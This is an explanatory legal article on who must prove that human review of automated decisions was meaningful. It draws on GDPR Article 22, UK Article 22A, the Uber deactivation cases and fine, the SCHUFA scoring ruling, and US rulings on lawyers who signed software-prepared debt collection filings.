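# Proving that human review of automated decisions was genuine: burden of proof and evidence

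## What has to be proved, and why it is disputed

In human review of automated decisions, a person checks what a machine recommends about someone, usually before the recommendation takes effect. Banks use software to score loan applications, insurers use it to assess claims, and public bodies use it to select benefit and tax files for investigation. Many laws and contracts treat a decision differently if a person took a real part in making it.

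In the simplest case, a bank refuses someone a loan, and the applicant suspects that a scoring model made the decision. The bank answers that the model only recommended a refusal and that an employee checked the file. Whether that is true depends on which screens the employee opened, how long she spent on them, and what her manager had told her to do with low scores. The applicant has only a refusal letter to go on, because the bank holds the logs and the instructions and employs the only witness.

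Regulators have found reasons to doubt that human review is always meaningful. The draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, recorded a complaint from the Dutch regulator that meaningful human intervention did not always follow when a selection tool had picked someone out, or that the tax authority had not yet been able to show that it did. The complaint's inclusion of both possibilities matters because a review that never happened looks the same from outside, and sometimes from inside, as one that nobody recorded.

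### Two ways in which review matters in law

Human review can take a decision outside a restriction in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The restriction applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Denying a social benefit has a legal effect, and the regulation's example of a similarly significant effect is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces this kind of restriction to a French statute of 1978, which barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assess a person's behaviour.

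The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), a joint work of the EU's data protection authorities that national regulators still quote, treats the rule, Article 22, as a general prohibition. A controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data) may make solely automated decisions this significant only if a contract makes them necessary, a specific law authorises them, or the person has given explicit consent. If a human really reviewed the case, the controller needs none of these exceptions. Organisations therefore have strong reasons to claim review. The fines can be large, as the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* shows, though Uber has appealed.

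In the UK, Article 22A of the UK GDPR, which the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* inserted, now calls a decision solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox) says that the new articles replace a ban that had narrow exceptions with a more permissive system of safeguards, and that they apply only from 5 February 2026. For most decisions since that date, an organisation that proves meaningful review shows that it did not owe the person those safeguards, which are information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention, and a way to contest the result. It no longer needs that proof to show that it could lawfully decide as it did. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data, remain under tighter restrictions.

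EU law may change too. According to Rijo, the Commission has tried to change the reading of Article 22 as a prohibition. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October, in *Digital rulebook* (2026), that the member states had agreed on their position on simplifying data protection rules.

An organisation may also have a duty to provide human review, in which case failing to provide it is itself a breach. Under Article 22(3), a person subject to an automated decision based on contract or consent can demand human intervention. A private promise can create a similar duty. If an insurance policy says that physicians decide claims and no physician did, the insurer has broken the policy. Policyholders make this kind of argument in US litigation against UnitedHealth.

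The parties have to prove different things in these situations. An organisation that wants to stay outside Article 22 must point to a review that came before the decision took effect, whereas the intervention that Article 22(3) guarantees comes afterwards, on request. Under a contract, the test depends on the wording of the promise. If the contract promises that a physician will decide, a nurse's conscientious check of a claim might well be meaningful review under data protection law and still breach the contract.

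### What counts as meaningful review

The Article 29 Working Party wrote that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". In its example, an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people "without any actual influence on the result", and the decisions remain solely automated. To count as human involvement, oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

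That test is short for such a difficult matter, and people complained about it from the start. Privacy International's *Submission on profiling guidance* (2017) agreed with the ban on fabricated involvement but asked for a fuller explanation of what qualifies. Eight years later, respondents to a consultation by the Dutch data protection authority still wanted clearer definitions and practical examples (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst*, 2025). National regulators have since filled in much of the detail. Their combined guidance breaks the test into six facts that someone can try to prove: the reviewer's authority, competence, information and time, the timing of the review, and the actual use of discretion.

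Authority means the power to change the outcome, in practice as well as on paper. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish regulator AEPD, gives the example of a prison officer who handles a parole file containing an algorithmic prediction of reoffending. The officer can change neither the prediction nor the judge's decision, so the officer's presence adds nothing. A subtler example comes from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft that preceded the authority's final guidance of July 2025. A manager receives an automatic alert that an employee is underperforming and sees at once that the system has linked it to the wrong person, but nobody has shown the manager how to make changes in the system.

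A competent reviewer needs to understand both the subject of the decision and the automated system. In the AEPD's example, someone reviewing an automated diagnosis needs the relevant medical specialty. Draft guidance from the UK regulator, the ICO, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), adds training in the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.

The regulators do not quite agree on what information a reviewer needs. The ICO asks the reviewer to take into account the data and factors on which the decision was based. Under the Dutch draft, reviewers should also have room to consider facts the algorithm never had, such as a dentist's appointment that explains why a warehouse worker clocked in late. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that if they have no such room, the decision may still count as solely automated. A diligent employee who can see only the algorithm's inputs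 might therefore fail the Dutch test, while the ICO's wording looks easier to satisfy.

Whether a reviewer had enough time can partly be calculated. The AEPD gives the example of a reviewer who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each, every day. That is 10,000 pages, or about 21 pages a minute over an eight-hour day, which is too fast for anyone to read and analyse them. However, no regulator has set a minimum time, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens thinks no ideal figure exists, because the time a case needs depends on the context.

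The person must also step in before the organisation applies the decision, while a change is still possible. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) told the Dutch tax authority in a letter that when software selects someone as a risk, significant consequences may follow only after meaningful human intervention. The ICO does not count the system's designers as human involvement because they finished their work long before anyone's case arose.

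The last of the six, the actual use of discretion, is the hardest to prove. The ICO wants reviewers to apply its criteria to every decision about a person. It rejects occasional spot checks because the unchecked cases have no human involvement. The dispute is therefore about what happened in the individual case, and evidence that the organisation generally reviews cases well can only support an inference about that.

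Even a genuine human decision at the end of the process may not be enough, because an earlier step can already count as an automated decision. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. In a letter to the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025), the government explained that Article 22 therefore applies if the outcome depends mainly on the score, even when a person takes the final decision. An organisation therefore has to show how much the score influenced the outcome, as well as who took the final decision.

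These documents carry different legal weight. The European guidelines interpret the GDPR but do not bind courts. The British text is a draft, and the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes it as groundwork for a statutory code of practice. Courts will have to take that code into account in relevant proceedings, as Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) explains.

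### Looking, being able to change, and judging

Much confusion in these disputes comes from treating three questions as one: whether anyone looked at the case, whether that person could have changed the outcome, and whether they exercised judgment. An organisation that says "a human reviewed it" has usually answered only the first. Each question depends on different facts and requires different evidence.

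| Question | Facts it turns on | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone look? | A person opened this file before the decision took effect | Audit logs (the system's record of who opened and changed what, and when), timestamps, staff rotas |
| Could they have changed the outcome? | Authority, competence, information, time | System permissions, written instructions, training records, the contents of the review screen, caseloads |
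| Did they exercise judgment? | Use of discretion in this case | Reasons specific to the case, requests for more information, override rates (the share of recommendations that reviewers change), tests with deliberately wrong recommendations, testimony |

A log entry showing that an employee opened a file at 10:14 and closed it at 10:15 doesn't establish whether the employee had permission to reverse the result. Even if a permission setting shows that a "reject recommendation" button existed, employees may not have felt free to press it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites Polish employment offices, where a handbook told staff that the system recorded every change they made. Staff had the power to go against the algorithm, but they feared punishment for errors and rarely did so.

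The more basic difficulty in proving judgment is that a reviewer who studies a file for twenty minutes and agrees with the machine leaves the same final entry, "approved", as one who agrees without reading it. The European test requires influence on the result, but it would be odd to read this as requiring disagreement, since a careful reviewer of an accurate system should agree most of the time. Agreement alone therefore proves neither side's case, and the parties have to rely on other evidence of how the review was done.

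The reviewer's own account may not help much either, because an honest employee can fail to exercise judgment without noticing, then sincerely testify that she considered every case on its merits. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lead people to discount their own knowledge or what they can see in front of them. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites a British study of London police officers, who overestimated the reliability of live facial recognition about three times as often as the facts justified. Privacy International had raised the problem in 2017, citing psychological research from 1999. It pointed to US judges who see a software score for the risk of reoffending, which can be decisive even though the judge formally decides. Some reviewers make the opposite error and distrust an algorithm that is more accurate than they are.

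### Burden and standard of proof

When the evidence is this ambiguous, the outcome can depend on the rules of proof. The legal burden of proof determines which party loses if a disputed fact remains unproved. The burden of substantiation requires a party to back a statement with concrete facts before the other side has to disprove it. The standard of proof is how sure the court must be to treat a fact as proved. In most English and American civil cases, "more likely than not" is enough.

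In the loan applicant's case, the bank tells the court that a trained employee reviewed the application. If the bank bears the burden of substantiation, it must also say who reviewed the file, when, what she consulted and why she agreed with the score. Suppose it does so, and the applicant replies that the same employee closed 300 files that day, which in an eight-hour day averages 96 seconds each. The bank answers that most of those files were trivial. If the judge finds the two accounts equally likely, whichever party bears the legal burden loses.

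The two burdens can fall on different parties. A court can leave the legal burden with the applicant but require the bank to describe the review first, on the ground that only the bank knows what happened.

In the European guidelines, the Article 29 Working Party expressly puts the burden of proof on the controller when a person objects to the use of their data. In the passage on human involvement, it tells controllers to make sure that oversight is meaningful. It also tells them to record how much human involvement there is, and at what stage, in their data protection impact assessment, the written risk analysis that the GDPR requires for high-risk uses. The passage contains no rule on who loses when that record is inconclusive.

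## Who must prove it under European and UK data protection law

When the record of a review is inconclusive, who loses depends on how a court reconciles two legal rules. The ordinary rule of civil procedure is that whoever asserts a fact must prove it, but the GDPR's accountability principle requires a controller to be able to demonstrate that it complies with the data protection principles. Much of the case law on reconciling the two is Dutch, because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam and its drivers have sued there repeatedly.

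### Two rules for the same facts

Article 150 of the Dutch code of civil procedure ordinarily requires a party that relies on the legal consequences of certain facts to prove those facts, unless a special rule, or reasonableness and fairness, lead to a different division of the burden of proof. Article 22 of the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions. If the refused loan applicant sues under it, the ordinary rule requires her to prove that nobody at the bank took a meaningful part in refusing her, even though she did not see how the bank handled her application.

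The GDPR seems to require the bank to prove that the review was genuine. Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for complying with the data protection principles, including lawfulness and fairness, and requires it to be able to demonstrate that compliance. Article 24(1) requires the controller to take measures that let it demonstrate compliance with the regulation as a whole. Zwenne's (2023) course slides on Dutch data protection law, *collectieve acties over de Avg & UAvg*, put these provisions next to Article 150 with a question mark between them.

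In March 2023, the Amsterdam District Court placed the burden of proof on Facebook in a collective action brought by a foundation. The court treated the GDPR as a special rule of the kind Article 150 allows for, so Facebook's Irish company had to prove that its processing was lawful and that it had informed users properly. The court added that the relevant facts lay mainly in the company's own domain. When Facebook argued that its legitimate interests justified using personal data for advertising, the court expected it to show how it had weighed those interests against its users'. The court ruled against Facebook on this point because it had said only that the two ran in parallel.

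The foundation also lost a point in that case. It argued that Facebook's American parent and Dutch subsidiary shared responsibility for the processing, but the court found this too general because the foundation never specified which processing it meant or how each company controlled it. A claimant who benefits from the accountability principle therefore still has to say what happened and who did it. For the loan applicant, that probably means identifying the refusal, its effect on her, and some reason to think that software made the decision, such as a reply within seconds. To get compensation, she must also show damage. Zwenne cites a Court of Justice ruling of May 2023, C-300/21, which held that an infringement alone does not create a right to compensation.

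### What the Court of Justice has decided

The EU's Court of Justice has put the burden of proof on controllers in several cases, none of them about human review. In C-175/20, decided in February 2022, the Latvian tax authority had asked a classified-advertising website for data about people selling cars. The Court held that the authority, as controller, had to show that it had tried to keep the amount of personal data to a minimum. In C-252/21, a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court said the controller must prove that it processes data lawfully, fairly and transparently.

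The closest parallel to a dispute about human review is Case C-340/21, decided in December 2023. Hackers broke into the systems of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and published data about millions of people. One of those people sued for compensation, and a Bulgarian court dismissed the claim because the claimant had not proved a failure to take security measures. The Court of Justice held that the agency had to prove its measures were appropriate. It relied on Articles 5(2) and 24 of the GDPR, together with the GDPR's article on security, and applied the rule to an ordinary claim for damages.

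In the same judgment, the Court refused to treat the leak itself as proof that security had been inadequate. By the same reasoning, a bad decision does not prove that nobody reviewed it. The Court also held that an expert report is not always necessary or sufficient to show that security was appropriate, because the national court has to examine the measures themselves. If a bank produced a consultant's favourable report on its review procedure, a court would presumably still have to examine the procedure itself.

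It is debatable whether these rulings extend to Article 22. The wording of Article 24 favours the claimant because it covers compliance with the whole regulation. The principle of lawfulness does too, since a controller that takes a prohibited decision is not processing data lawfully. There is also a practical argument that few people could use Article 22 if they had to prove what happened inside the controller's office.

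The controller's best reply is that C-340/21 concerned the duty to secure data, which applies to every controller, and the only dispute was whether the agency had done enough. Article 22 applies only once someone establishes that a decision was solely automated. On this view, the claimant must prove that a rule applied to the case before the accountability principle makes the controller prove that it obeyed the rule.

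That reply has some merit, but it probably goes too far. Meaningful human review is what makes the decision permissible, so a controller that relies on it is explaining why its processing was lawful, and the Court of Justice has already required controllers to prove lawfulness. A national court could reasonably put the legal burden on the controller once the claimant has shown a significant decision in which software played a large part. However, none of these rulings requires it to do so, and C-340/21 does not settle the matter for Article 22.

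The disagreement also matters less often than it might seem, because a court can decide a case on the burden of substantiation before it reaches the legal burden, as happened in the Uber cases.

### What a regulator must prove before it can fine

Regulators can use the accountability principle to demand evidence from a controller, but they bear a burden of proof themselves when they want to fine it. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21, December 2023), the Court of Justice held that an authority may fine a controller only if it establishes that the controller committed the infringement intentionally or negligently. The authority does not have to show that a director knew about the infringement. A controller that must have been aware of the nature of its conduct cannot avoid a fine by claiming that it did not know it was breaching the GDPR.

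To fine a controller under Article 22, a regulator therefore has to establish that:

- the controller took a decision about a person;
- the decision had a legal or similarly significant effect;
- nobody took a meaningful part in it before it took effect;
- the controller acted intentionally or negligently.

If the controller says that the person consented, or that a contract made the automated decision necessary, it has to support that exception itself.

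Large fines also trigger criminal-law safeguards. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, an accused party is presumed innocent, and Dutch administrative courts give a fined party the benefit of the doubt. These safeguards are in tension with the accountability principle in Article 5(2). If a company says that staff reviewed 5,000 decisions but cannot produce a single record of it, the regulator may infer that no review took place. The inference is strong if a real review would have left traces in the system. But the regulator must still persuade a court that the inference is right, and cannot rely on Article 5(2) alone to prove an infringement of Article 22.

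A regulator with an incomplete file can still order the controller to change its process, which does not require proof of fault. It can also treat the controller's inability to demonstrate compliance as an infringement of Article 5(2) in its own right. Infringements of Article 5 fall in the GDPR's higher band of fines. The Dutch regulator's complaint about the tax authority is compatible with both approaches.

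### Uber in 2021: accounts that nobody contested

In February 2021 the Amsterdam District Court annulled Uber's decisions to deactivate the accounts of a group of drivers it had accused of fraud. The order, reproduced in UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021), describes the deactivations as "automated decisions". The court gave judgment by default because Uber had not appeared.

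Weeks later the same court ruled on similar deactivations, and this time Uber had answered. Uber said that its software looked for signs of fraud and that a specialised team then investigated each signal, using internal protocols and its own knowledge and experience. Two members of the team had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, the court concluded from this explanation that meaningful human intervention had taken place.

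That conclusion depended on Uber's description of its team, which the court accepted because the drivers had not contested it. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) points out that Dutch civil procedure treats a statement as proved if the other side does not contest it. The paper calls the case clear-cut because a whole team took the decisions, but it was clear-cut only on Uber's account, which the court had not tested.

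Within a few weeks, the same court treated Uber's fraud deactivations first as automated and then as human decisions. Neither judgment is good evidence of what Uber's staff actually did, because the court had no response to the drivers' claims in February or to Uber's in March.

According to the transport news site Pitane Blue, the drivers' unions objected that the March rulings placed too much of the burden of proof on workers. The complaint is understandable, since the drivers could not know what a fraud team did with their files. But a party can contest a statement without knowing whether it is true. The drivers could have denied that the review was meaningful and demanded to know who had looked at each file, when, and what they had found apart from the software's signal.

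The March rulings also show that claimants must establish that a decision significantly affected them before human review becomes relevant. Drivers had brought related cases against Uber and Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, over the software that managed their work. Gellert and colleagues explain that the court rejected the claim about Uber's matching of drivers to passengers because the drivers had not adequately explained why it affected them significantly. Most of the claims against Ola failed for similar reasons. The drivers succeeded on Ola's automatic penalties, which had an obvious effect because they took money from a driver when the system classed a ride as invalid.

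### Uber in 2023: the facts that were missing

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the deactivation ruling for three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* sets out Uber's defence on appeal, which had hardly changed. Uber argued that software applied dozens of rules to detect fraud, that two members of the operational risk team took the final decision, and that protocols required them to analyse other facts and circumstances as well as the software's output.

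This time the drivers disputed Uber's description of its human review, and the court found that it lacked detail. Uber had not explained how its employees had influenced the decisions or what qualifications they had. The court also saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. It concluded that the review had been "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", as translated in a note for Fountain Court by Jacob Turner, a barrister who had advised the drivers' lawyer on parts of the case. The court therefore held that the deactivations were solely automated and infringed Article 22.

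The fourth driver, whom the judgment calls plaintiff 3, lost. Uber said that someone had interviewed this driver in person before the deactivation, and nobody disputed it. The court thought this made actual human intervention sufficiently plausible.

| Fact | March 2021 | April 2023, drivers 1, 2 and 4 | April 2023, driver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's account of the team, the protocols and the joint decision | Uncontested, so accepted | Contested, and too general | The same general account |
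| How employees influenced the outcome | Not tested | Not explained | Plausible because of the interview |
| Contact with the driver before deactivation | Not decisive | No evidence of any | A personal interview, undisputed |
| Result | Human decision | Solely automated decision | Human intervention plausible |

The comparison between the drivers is unusually informative because the company, software, team and protocols were the same, and the cases differed mainly in what Uber could say about each one. Driver 3 had also received a message describing the suspected behaviour, while the other three had received messages without specific details, but the court relied on the interview.

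An interview shows that an employee engaged with the driver before the decision took effect, but not that the interviewer could reverse the software's finding or listened with an open mind. The European guidance does not require an interview for human review to be meaningful, and a reviewer could study the route data carefully without speaking to the driver. The court seems to have used the interview as evidence that a person had really dealt with the case, and without one Uber needed other evidence of this.

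Uber's protocols told employees to consider facts beyond the software's signal. If they did so for driver 1, Uber should have been able to find some trace of which facts they considered and why those facts pointed to fraud. Two named employees could have explained the file, their training and their reasons. A general account of the procedure, however detailed, could not replace this evidence, because it would have been equally true whether the review was careful or careless.

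Zwenne's slides refer to this Court of Appeal judgment and, beside the reference, raise the possibility of a partial reversal of the burden of proof, again with a question mark. A more modest explanation is that Uber held all the relevant information and failed to substantiate its denial, so the court could accept the drivers' version without moving the legal burden. On this reading, the judgment supports a demanding burden of substantiation for controllers, but it does not settle who loses if both sides give full accounts and the judge remains unsure.

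*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the three appeal rulings of that day, criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation of an algorithm to solely automated decisions. Even after the appeal, therefore, drivers may have to prove that no human took a meaningful part in a decision before they receive the information that would help them prove it. Metikoš prefers the broader view that the Austrian data protection authority took in 2020.

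The court did order Uber to explain the automated decisions, rejecting its argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything. Uber did not comply adequately. The drivers' union ADCU reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that in October 2023 the District Court ordered Uber to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day, in a case about two drivers, from the UK and Portugal. Uber owed the penalties for failing to provide information that a court had ordered it to disclose, although people sometimes mistakenly cite them as a punishment for fake human review.

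### The 2026 fine: no reviewer at all

A complaint from France led to a much larger penalty. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French regulator, CNIL, on behalf of Uber drivers (171, by the European Data Protection Board's count). The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, led the case because Uber's main European establishment is in Amsterdam. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes how the two regulators analysed the evidence together. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million for failing to inform drivers and €290 million for transferring their data outside the EU.

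On 21 August 2026 the Dutch authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber for events between 2018 and 2022. It found that Uber had made solely automated decisions about drivers and had not told them enough about this. The decisions were temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The CNIL refers to "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, calculated that the fine was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%.

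Uber disputes part of the factual finding. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not make them permanent without human review. It also said that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 in Europe losing their accounts over low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). In *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, Gore-Langton (2026) instead reports Uber as saying that it "no longer" deactivated accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which suggests that it once did. The journalists' paraphrasing may explain the difference, but it would be an obvious point on which to question Uber's witnesses on appeal.

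Uber has appealed, so the finding may be overturned. On 8 October 2026, the European Data Protection Board reported that there was no final court decision. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis in which close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under challenge.

The fine covers different decisions from those in the 2023 judgment, which concerned drivers who had permanently lost their accounts over alleged fraud, supposedly after two employees had agreed. The CNIL's list does not include permanent deactivations for fraud. The Dutch authority based its case on decisions in which it found no reviewer, so it did not have to prove that a review by employees was token.

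That was the easier case to prove, because the absence of any reviewer is a fact about how a system works. If the software has a rule that closes an account when its rating falls below 4.5, and the process doesn't send the case to an employee first, the rule is evidence about every account it closed. The logs can confirm this if closures follow within seconds of the rating change, at all hours, with no employee's name attached. If the company says the regulator has misunderstood, it can name the people who took the decisions. With 126 drivers in a year, the parties could go through every file.

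Token review leaves more ambiguous evidence. An employee's name appears in the log, and she was required under a protocol to use her own judgment. The regulator has to show that she did not, or that her judgment could not have changed the outcome, and the answer may vary between employees and between cases. If one reviewer read every file and another approved whatever appeared on the screen, proof that the second was careless does not show that the first reviewer's decisions were solely automated.

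Even after a finding that no human took part in a decision, the parties can still dispute its legal effect. Uber might argue that a suspension did not significantly affect the driver if a person lifted it after an hour. The regulators answer that a blocked driver cannot accept rides or earn money through the app. How long a suspension must last to count as significant may matter a good deal on appeal, because it is harder for Uber to claim that a person took part in temporary suspensions than in permanent ones.

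### Proving that a score decided the outcome

Claimants face a different problem when one company produces a score and another takes the decision. In the SCHUFA case, C-634/21, a person in Germany could not get a loan after SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, gave the lender a score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court of Justice rejected that defence where the lender draws strongly on the score, so the dispute is now over how strongly a particular lender relied on it.

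The proof of reliance in that case came from the German court that referred the questions. It had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal, and the Court of Justice took this as given. The Court's Advocate General, whose opinion Zwenne quotes, had similarly reasoned that the score generally determined the lender's decision in advance, so the lender's step was purely formal. Neither the opinion nor the judgment sets a percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

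Later claimants cannot assume that a court will make the same finding about another lender, partly because they may not be suing the party that holds the evidence. The bank knows how it used the score, while a credit agency such as SCHUFA knows how it calculated the score but may not know whether a particular bank employee looked beyond it. The accountability principle is therefore harder to apply here than to Uber, which ran both the software and the risk team.

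A high refusal rate also does not settle whether human review was genuine. If a bank refuses 990 of every 1,000 applicants whose scores fall below a threshold, it may be following the score automatically, or it may be responding to the same unpaid debts that lowered the score. Cases where the score was poor but the rest of the file was good are more informative. If the bank refused these applicants too, and its instructions set a minimum score, the claimant has a strong argument that the score determined the decision.

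Most decisions reported since the SCHUFA ruling have favoured the people who were scored. According to PPC Land, the Austrian data protection authority ruled in September 2025 that automated credit scoring indicators were unlawful under Article 22, and a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain individual scores. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld a regulator's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

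These results are weak evidence of how an individual would fare alone. In Berlin a regulator had already investigated and issued the order, so no customer had to prove how the company used the scores. The sequence of events probably helped too, because an employee's visit can't count as review of a check result that the company has already acted on. Someone suing a credit agency over one refused loan has neither advantage.

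Uber faces a large civil claim that may again be more about the effect on drivers than about human review. The foundation Stichting WIE International alleges in its summons, published as *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, that Uber's software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human intervention. It seeks compensation for drivers in seven countries. The claim about ride matching failed in 2021 because the drivers did not explain how matching affected them, although in 2023 the Court of Appeal largely granted their requests for information about matching and pricing. The foundation's economic consultants now estimate that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset came to earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. These estimates are preliminary, and no court has yet tested them.

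### The UK rules and the plan to rewrite Article 22

The UK has kept the accountability principle in its own version of the GDPR, so a British claimant can make the same argument about the burden of proof. British courts may take into account the Court of Justice's rulings in C-175/20, C-340/21 and SCHUFA but do not have to follow them, because the Court decided those cases after the UK had left the EU's legal order. By default, the ordinary civil rule requires the claimant to prove the breach, and a court would have to decide how far the accountability principle changes that rule.

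The new Article 22A does not allocate the burden either. Under it, however, anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision. This makes the influence of a score relevant in every case and gives claimants a reason to ask for evidence about it. Ministers can also specify in regulations when human involvement counts as meaningful. If they did so for a certain kind of credit decision, for example, the parties would argue about whether the facts matched the regulations, which could be much easier to prove than whether a reviewer exercised judgment.

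The UK regulator must be satisfied that an organisation has failed to comply before it can impose a penalty. Because the new rules permit most solely automated decisions, the regulator would now normally have to show both that nobody reviewed the case and that the organisation withheld one of the required safeguards, such as a way to contest the decision.

The European Commission proposed a change in a similar direction in November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. PPC Land describes the proposal as turning Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. A company could justify an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The member states have agreed their position, but the proposal is not yet law and the existing Article 22 still applies.

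PPC Land suggests that the proposed text would have changed the analysis of Uber's conduct. That is true of Uber's legal defence, but closing an account by software without any human involvement would still be a solely automated decision. Uber would have had a better chance of arguing that its contracts with drivers made such decisions necessary, and it would have had to support that argument with evidence about fraud, ratings and the number of cases.

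The change would also give controllers less reason to claim a review they cannot prove. A bank with fast, poorly documented checks might do better to admit that software decides and rely on the contract. It would then owe the applicant human intervention on request, and any dispute about whether a person really considered the case would arise at that later stage.

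## Who must prove it in US courts and against government bodies

No general federal law in the United States protects people from solely automated decisions or requires organisations to prove that their human review was genuine. Someone who suspects that a review was not genuine has to sue under another rule, such as a ban on deceptive statements, a contract, or a public body's duty to consider each case individually. The plaintiff, or the agency that brings the case, normally has to prove that the review did not happen or was not genuine, so the organisation wins if the evidence is evenly balanced.

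A claim can also fail before anyone weighs the evidence. A court dismisses a lawsuit at the outset if the alleged facts do not make the claim plausible. Only a plaintiff who gets past that stage can use discovery, in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. The refused loan applicant would therefore need to know something about the bank's procedure before she could make the bank describe it. The defendant can later ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, by pointing out that the plaintiff has no evidence on something she must prove.

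### Lawyers who signed what software had prepared

American courts have examined empty review most closely in debt collection. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act (FDCPA) bans misleading statements by debt collectors, including a false implication that a message comes from a lawyer. Under the doctrine of "meaningful attorney involvement", courts reason that a debtor who sees a lawyer's signature will assume a lawyer has considered the case. If no lawyer has, the collector has deceived the debtor, even if the debt is real.

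The leading case is *Clomon v. Jackson*, which a federal appeals court in New York decided in 1993. District judge McNulty (2014) recounts its facts in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP*. A collection company sent about a million letters a year for one magazine publisher, on its general counsel's letterhead and with a copy of his signature. One of them demanded $9.42. The lawyer had approved the standard text and the computerised procedure, but nobody at the company looked at individual files. The appeals court held that his signature falsely implied he had formed an opinion about how to handle that debtor's case.

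Later defendants could at least say that a lawyer had looked at the accounts. In *Nielsen v. Dickerson* (2002), the lawyer spent perhaps a few seconds on each account, checking the client's data for gaps and errors. Another appeals court called this a "veneer" of compliance because he had not independently assessed any debt. In *Miller*, a New York case, the appeals court refused to set a minimum standard of review and sent the case back for more evidence about what the lawyers had done. The trial judge then decided that a debtor's name, address and balance were not enough for a professional judgment, and that a lawyer had to look at documents such as the credit card agreement before suing.

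McNulty's own case concerned Daniel Bock, whom the New Jersey law firm Pressler & Pressler sued in 2011 over a credit card debt of about $8,000. The firm's client, a debt buyer, sent it the data electronically. Software and non-lawyer employees checked the data for problems such as bankruptcy or a missing address, then used it to fill in a standard complaint. The complaint joined a queue for the firm's one reviewing lawyer in New Jersey, who compared two screens and typed "GD", for "good", to add his electronic signature. He usually reviewed 300 to 400 complaints a day.

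According to the firm's computer records, Bock's complaint was open for four seconds. The lawyer reviewed 673 complaints that day, approved 663 and rejected ten. Bock won on summary judgment largely with the firm's evidence, since the lawyer's sworn statement confirmed both figures.

Some accounts misreport the four seconds. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB and FTC File Joint Amicus Brief in FDCPA Case* (2015) calls it the lawyer's average time per complaint, but McNulty's opinion gives it as the time spent on the complaint against Bock. At an average of four seconds, the lawyer would have finished all 673 complaints in about 45 minutes. The distinction matters because a time recorded for the plaintiff's own file is much better evidence than an average.

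There was other evidence besides the short review time. Under McNulty's test, a signed complaint is misleading unless the lawyer has drafted or carefully reviewed it and made a reasonable inquiry into whether the claim is sound. Nobody at the firm had read Bock's agreement with the bank or the document that supposedly transferred his debt to the debt buyer, yet the complaint alleged that the debt buyer owned the account. McNulty wrote that he might have given the four seconds less weight if the lawyer had learned what was in those documents some other way. A claimant can use the same approach by identifying a document that any real review would have involved and showing that nobody opened it.

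A high volume of cases is weaker evidence on its own. McNulty's opinion mentions a Maryland case in which one lawyer was counsel of record in about 11,668 other collection cases. The judge accepted that a complaint filed without enough review could be misleading, but dismissed the suit because the plaintiff had alleged too little about the lawyer's involvement and the firm's review process. The plaintiff may have been right about the firm but had no way to find out.

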